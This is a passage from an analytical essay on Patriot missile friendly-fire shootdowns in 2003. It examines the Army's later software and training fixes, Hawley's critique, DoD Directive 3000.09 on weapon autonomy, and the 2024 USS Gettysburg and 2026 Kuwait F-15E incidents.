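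A general warning would probably not have changed the crew's decision, because they had nothing to weigh against the symbol and the missing IFF reply. Practice on jets wrongly displayed as missiles would have been more likely to change it.

A written limit on self-defense could have worked if it had forced a delay of, say, 20 seconds, which was possible for a crew with a minute to act but not for one with ten seconds. It would also have required soldiers to wait while a missile seemed to be flying at them, and some crews would have fired anyway.

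Only the commanders who set the rules of engagement could have made such a limit binding. The air defense school could advise waiting, but it could not take away a battery's right to defend itself. The test findings would therefore have had to reach the headquarters running the war, beyond the Army's schools and units. After the second shootdown, which brought the deaths to three airmen, the Air Force removed the right to fire in self-defense, so a restriction was possible.

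A limit on automatic mode would probably have made no difference, because the evidence indicates that a person authorized this launch.

The most promising response to a warning would have been to order the missile criteria narrowed before the Tornado took off. But someone would first have had to realize that friendly aircraft could meet those criteria. If the full test reports were as vague about misclassification as the public accounts are, an officer who read all of them might still not have thought to change the criteria.

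### Whether a warning would have saved the F/A-18

By 2 April the crews had seen false missiles for weeks and knew without a test report that Patriot could be wrong. The standby measure is the only case in which knowledge of the problem changed procedures before a shootdown, but it did not prevent White's death.

If Hawley's account is right, the measure failed because the tactical director did not know, or had forgotten, that moving the launchers to ready would fire them. The test findings would not have corrected this, because another warning that the computer misclassified aircraft would not have reminded him which mode the batteries were in. He needed practice with the new procedure, which was at most ten days old.

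A written limit on automatic mode would have had a better chance. In semi-automatic mode someone would still have had to approve the track, giving the crew an opportunity to check its speed, as the officers of the battery that held its fire did for the other F/A-18. But two batteries and the command post all believed they were watching a missile, and they might well have approved the shot anyway.

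The Army also probably would not have written a limit on automatic mode strict enough to apply that night. Even Hawley accepts automatic mode against a mass missile attack, so a sensible limit might have allowed it whenever commanders expected such an attack. The battalion was expecting heavy attacks at the Karbala Gap, so its commanders could have followed the limit and still left the batteries in automatic mode.

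## Changes to Patriot and its crews since 2004

The first corrections to Patriot were orders. After the shootdowns, according to Trench Art, commanders barred crews from putting launchers in fully automatic modes and told pilots to use unencrypted IFF, which was more reliable. The Air Force had also taken away the batteries' right to fire without its approval. Changing how the computer classified tracks required new software.

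### PDB-6 and the fire coordination center

The Army called the new software Post-Deployment Build 6, or PDB-6. Hawley wrote in 2007 that it addressed many of the faults that had surfaced in the war, including those generally thought to have contributed to the shootdowns. He described the fixes as "wide-ranging" but did not list them or say whether they narrowed the criteria for anti-radiation missiles, the change that would have mattered most for the Tornado.

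*PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)*, part of the Pentagon operational test office's report on fiscal year 2005, describes an early trial. On 17 November 2005, at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, a battery running PDB-6 detected and tracked a ballistic missile target and shared the track over Link 16, a military data link. The interceptor, an improved PAC-2, missed. Six days earlier, three PAC-3s had missed another target, and the battery fired the third only because of a false report that a launch had failed. When the report was written, the Army was still looking for the causes.

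These trials measured whether Patriot could hit a target, and the report does not mention friendly aircraft in either of them. The test office wrote that, to evaluate a whole battalion, the Army needed simulators that would load real Patriot equipment with realistic numbers and types of targets, "including friendly aircraft". It recommended fielding one or two more such simulators as soon as possible. It also wanted the Army to test Patriot during joint and coalition exercises with many different types of aircraft. The services had already been running exercises with friendly aircraft since the 1980s.

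The Army also planned to change who decided to fire. It added a fire coordination center, which Hawley compares to the combat information center on a Navy cruiser, to the battalion command post. If the idea worked, this center would replace the usual combination of battery van and command post as the "trigger-puller" for Patriot units. Hawley saw the plan as an implicit admission that two people in a van could no longer run engagements.

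He thought the center would first have to prove that it understood the air picture better and could decide in time. Both conditions would have been hard to meet in 2003. The battery that shot down the Tornado had no data link to battalion, and on 2 April the command post made the same mistake as its batteries. A fire coordination center would have helped that night only if it had information from outside Patriot.

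### The operational test of 2006

A Patriot unit trained on PDB-6 from the fall of 2005 to the summer of 2006 to prepare for an operational test. Hawley's team, the test's human performance evaluators, became alarmed during the training. The unit was completing its scheduled events, but individuals and crews were not reaching the required level of performance. The training did not concentrate on air battle operations, which were the core of the test. Its standards were too low, and soldiers got poor feedback.

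Hawley wrote that fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were "still all-too-frequent" during the test. His examples of those conditions were dropped tracks, wrongly correlated tracks and lost network connections. A dropped track can be dangerous even when the radar soon finds the aircraft again, because the system may open a new track without the friendly identity that someone had attached to the old one.

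Hawley compares these events to those of 2003 but gives no count and does not say whether any crew engaged a jet that the system displayed as a missile. The conditions he names mostly concern the shared air picture. The test therefore shows that crews using PDB-6 still fired on friendly aircraft in simulation, but not that the classification fault survived the upgrade.

The poor training also made the test weaker evidence about the software. If crews fired on friendly aircraft about as often as before, the new software might have been no better, or it might have been better and the crews worse. Hawley borrows the term "hollow test" from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, for a test that meets the requirement to hold an event but adds little knowledge about the system. In 1990, he and a colleague had reported that poor preparation of soldiers was one of the most common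 reasons operational tests failed to answer their questions.

### The request to release PDB-6

The Army's evaluation center reached one clear conclusion, that PDB-6 required more of operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for. Hawley took this to mean that Patriot had become too complex for its crews to use effectively unless training changed.

Hawley describes "enormous pressure" on his team to support a conditional release, in which the Army would issue the software and fix the remaining problems later. The team argued that the control and training problems were serious, but the release request contained what he calls the usual "all is well with the system" comments. It mostly left out the human performance and training problems, although they resembled those that the Army's board of inquiry had linked to the shootdowns.

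The Army's test categories made this easier by treating soldiers' performance as a matter of "supportability" rather than of system performance. Hawley thinks this classification encouraged testers to concentrate on hardware and software.

There was still a reasonable case for releasing PDB-6, since if it corrected real faults, holding it back would have left units with the older software. But the request should have included the test's findings. It could have supported the release and still warned commanders that crews needed more training before they relied on PDB-6. Hawley does not say what the Army decided, though his report mentions training plans for two later versions.

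### Teaching crews to question the symbol

After the test, the air defense school began work on better training. Hawley's team also used a simulator to demonstrate new methods in the 5th Battalion, 52nd Air Defense Artillery. Riggs had followed that battalion in 2003, and its Echo Battery had shot down the F/A-18. Hawley called the demonstration a tentative first step.

Hawley reported that training had changed by 2017. He thought the most important correction was that the Army now accepted that Patriot was not always right. Crews trained on incidents like those of 2003, and instructors taught and encouraged them to query the system to confirm or reject its classifications and identifications. The Army had also increased oversight of engagement decisions.

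Alpha Battery's check on the other F/A-18 suggests that a query would have been useful on 2 April 2003, if the crew had time to make one. It would have been less useful in the Tornado shootdown, because a descending jet can fly as fast as some anti-radiation missiles.

Hawley's 2017 account also lists what the Army had not corrected:

- The Army had not substantially lengthened individual or unit training.
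- Most changes were additions to older courses, and the Army had not adopted the new approaches that specialists recommended.
- Soldiers still left the consoles before they became truly proficient.
- Automatic mode was still mostly all-or-nothing.
- Operational tests of software upgrades still produced incidents like those of 2003.

The incidents in testing were most common when events departed from the script and operators faced situations they had not trained for. This fits his team's 2006 warning against training crews only on the anomalies of 2003, although he does not name the later tests or say how often the incidents occurred.

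Hawley concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". In 2007 he had seen promise in the fire coordination center and in a planned integrated command system for air and missile defense. By January 2017 he was less hopeful, writing that the programs for Patriot's successors were going into service with too many unresolved problems, as Patriot had. This is one well-placed critic's judgement, and the Army may have changed its training and tests since then.

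### The Air Force's control over Patriot shots

According to Hawley, the Air Force still held engagement authority for every Patriot shot in 2017. This is the only correction that does not depend on the computer being right or the crew noticing its errors.

As in 2003, the protection depends on what the controller knows and on whether there is time to ask, and with ballistic missiles there often isn't. Commanders could approve such shots in advance, but then the computer's classification would again decide which tracks crews could engage. Hawley does not say how the Air Force handled this problem.

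A 2026 interview suggests that senior commanders still direct engagements. In TWZ's *Retired Patriot Battalion Commander On The Challenges Of Defeating Iran’s Barrages*, David Shank, a former head of the Army's air defense school, described a "decision maker" who directs a lower unit to engage a specific target. He was explaining how investigators would examine a failed intercept by THAAD, another Army missile defense system, and did not say which service the decision maker belonged to, so his remarks do not confirm that the Air Force still controls Patriot shots.

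Shank also said that one Patriot battery's radar can, within range limits, provide tracks for another battery, and that one battalion can do the same for another battalion's launchers. This would make a battery less isolated than the one that shot down the Tornado, but it would not necessarily catch a wrong classification, since a shared track can spread the same error to more crews.

### Directive 3000.09

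In November 2012 the Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it revised in January 2023. The directive covers autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets by themselves, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a person has selected. Patriot has modes of both kinds. Both versions require that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

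The directive also sets requirements for testing, design and training. Several of them correspond closely to what went wrong with Patriot:

| What the directive requires | Patriot before and during the 2003 war |
|---|---|
| Realistic testing, to show that the weapon works as expected where soldiers will use it | Tests found misclassified tracks, but nobody tested whether operators would catch them |
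| A design that minimizes failures that could lead to unintended engagements | Software upgrades did not fully correct the misclassification |
| Controls that trained operators can readily understand | An order to make launchers ready caused them to fire |
| Training and written procedures that explain what the weapon can and cannot do | Hawley found that neither covered misclassified tracks |

As written, the directive would have covered much of this failure. Its training requirement is the most relevant, because the crews needed to know about a limitation that Army tests had found. The requirement also applies in semi-automatic mode, which the battery that shot down the Tornado was probably using.

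But the directive does not set a maximum rate for unintended engagements or say how many hours of training are enough. Under it, officials could have read the same test reports, concluded that operators would compensate, and considered the requirement met. It also makes the military services responsible for training their operators, so enforcement depends largely on the organizations that had left the problem uncorrected before.

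The directive's strictest safeguard, a review by senior Pentagon officials, would probably not have applied to Patriot. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from this review, along with human-supervised weapons that defend occupied sites against sudden or mass attacks. The second exemption describes Patriot's automatic mode against ballistic missiles.

Writing before the 2023 revision, Hawley doubted that such a policy would change much, because in his experience the older legal requirement for "positive human control" had little effect on how the Army developed or used Patriot.

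Some causes of the Tornado's loss were also outside the directive's scope. It governs weapons, so it would not have fixed the jet's transponder, moved the jet's route away from the battery, or delivered the battery's missing communications equipment.

### Mode 5 and the loss over the Red Sea

Mode 5, a newer encrypted IFF code, has replaced Mode 4 in US service. An aircraft still has to receive the signal and reply to it, and the unit that sent the signal has to receive and display the reply. Mode 5 therefore would not help if the transponder had no power, which was the most likely fault in the Tornado.

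On 22 December 2024, during Houthi attacks from Yemen, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18F over the Red Sea with an SM-2, a ship-launched surface-to-air missile. The ship had misidentified the jet, which was returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. Both crew members ejected and survived. A second SM-2 narrowly missed another F/A-18.

A year later, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) named three contributing factors. The cruiser and the carrier group had too few chances to train together, the group lacked cohesion, and the cruiser's crew lacked "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague is making a mistake. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the investigation found the shootdown entirely avoidable.

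TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives more of the investigators' evidence. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and took no part in planning that day's strike on the Houthis. Its Link 16 connection had been failing. Its IFF equipment had several intermittent faults, including one that kept Mode 5 replies off the display, and the sailors on watch did not know the system was not working. A nearby radar aircraft had problems with its radar. Crew members ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

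An opinion post on the blog Station HYPO, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, adds that the ship's missile system automatically sends a Mode 5 query before each shot and will not fire at a target that replies validly. If so, the failure must have affected more than the display, but the post is a weak source for how the system works.

The investigators nevertheless held the captain responsible, writing that his decision was wrong "when measured against the totality of information available" to him. They also found that people at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. The Navy relieved the captain a little over a month afterward.

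A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet and that the Navy and its contractors had worked to fix the software. The Navy has spent more than $55 million to address faults in Aegis, the combat system on its cruisers and destroyers, and has introduced 15 training initiatives. Unlike the Army after 2003, the Navy published many of its investigators' findings on both the equipment and the crew.

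The Navy did not say in its summary whether the computer or the crew first took the jet for a missile, and it did not blame automatic operation. The case shows that faulty identification equipment still put friendly aircraft at risk in 2024, but it is not evidence about Patriot's software.

### Reports from Ukraine and Kuwait

Ukraine lost its first F-16 in August 2024, and Trench Art mentions unconfirmed reports that a Ukrainian Patriot shot it down. If the reports are correct, Patriot was still a risk to friendly aircraft two decades after the American fratricides of 2003. The reports do not show what the system displayed or why the crew fired.

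On 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti time, three US Air Force F-15Es went down over Kuwait during the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) said that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had mistakenly shot them down during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. Air Data News noted that CENTCOM did not specify whether the weapon was fired from the ground or from an aircraft.

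Two days later, The Wall Street Journal reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles and brought down all three jets. The Journal relied on three people familiar with initial reports, and Air & Space Forces Magazine had a similar account, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026). TWZ, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026), could not independently confirm the story.

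A commentary published that week, New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026), said without offering evidence that the "general consensus" pointed to a Kuwaiti Patriot. It also questioned why Patriot's software would mistake an F-15 for a ballistic missile, which looks very different on radar. This is not a good argument against a Patriot, because the same reasoning would have ruled out the F/A-18 shootdown in 2003. But the reports of a Kuwaiti fighter are more specific and come from named news organizations, so a fighter is the more likely explanation.

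In September 2026, Valduga reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that data compiled by the US Congressional Research Service listed the three F-15Es as friendly-fire losses. That label would apply whether they were hit by a missile from a Kuwaiti fighter, a Patriot or any other Kuwaiti air defense weapon.
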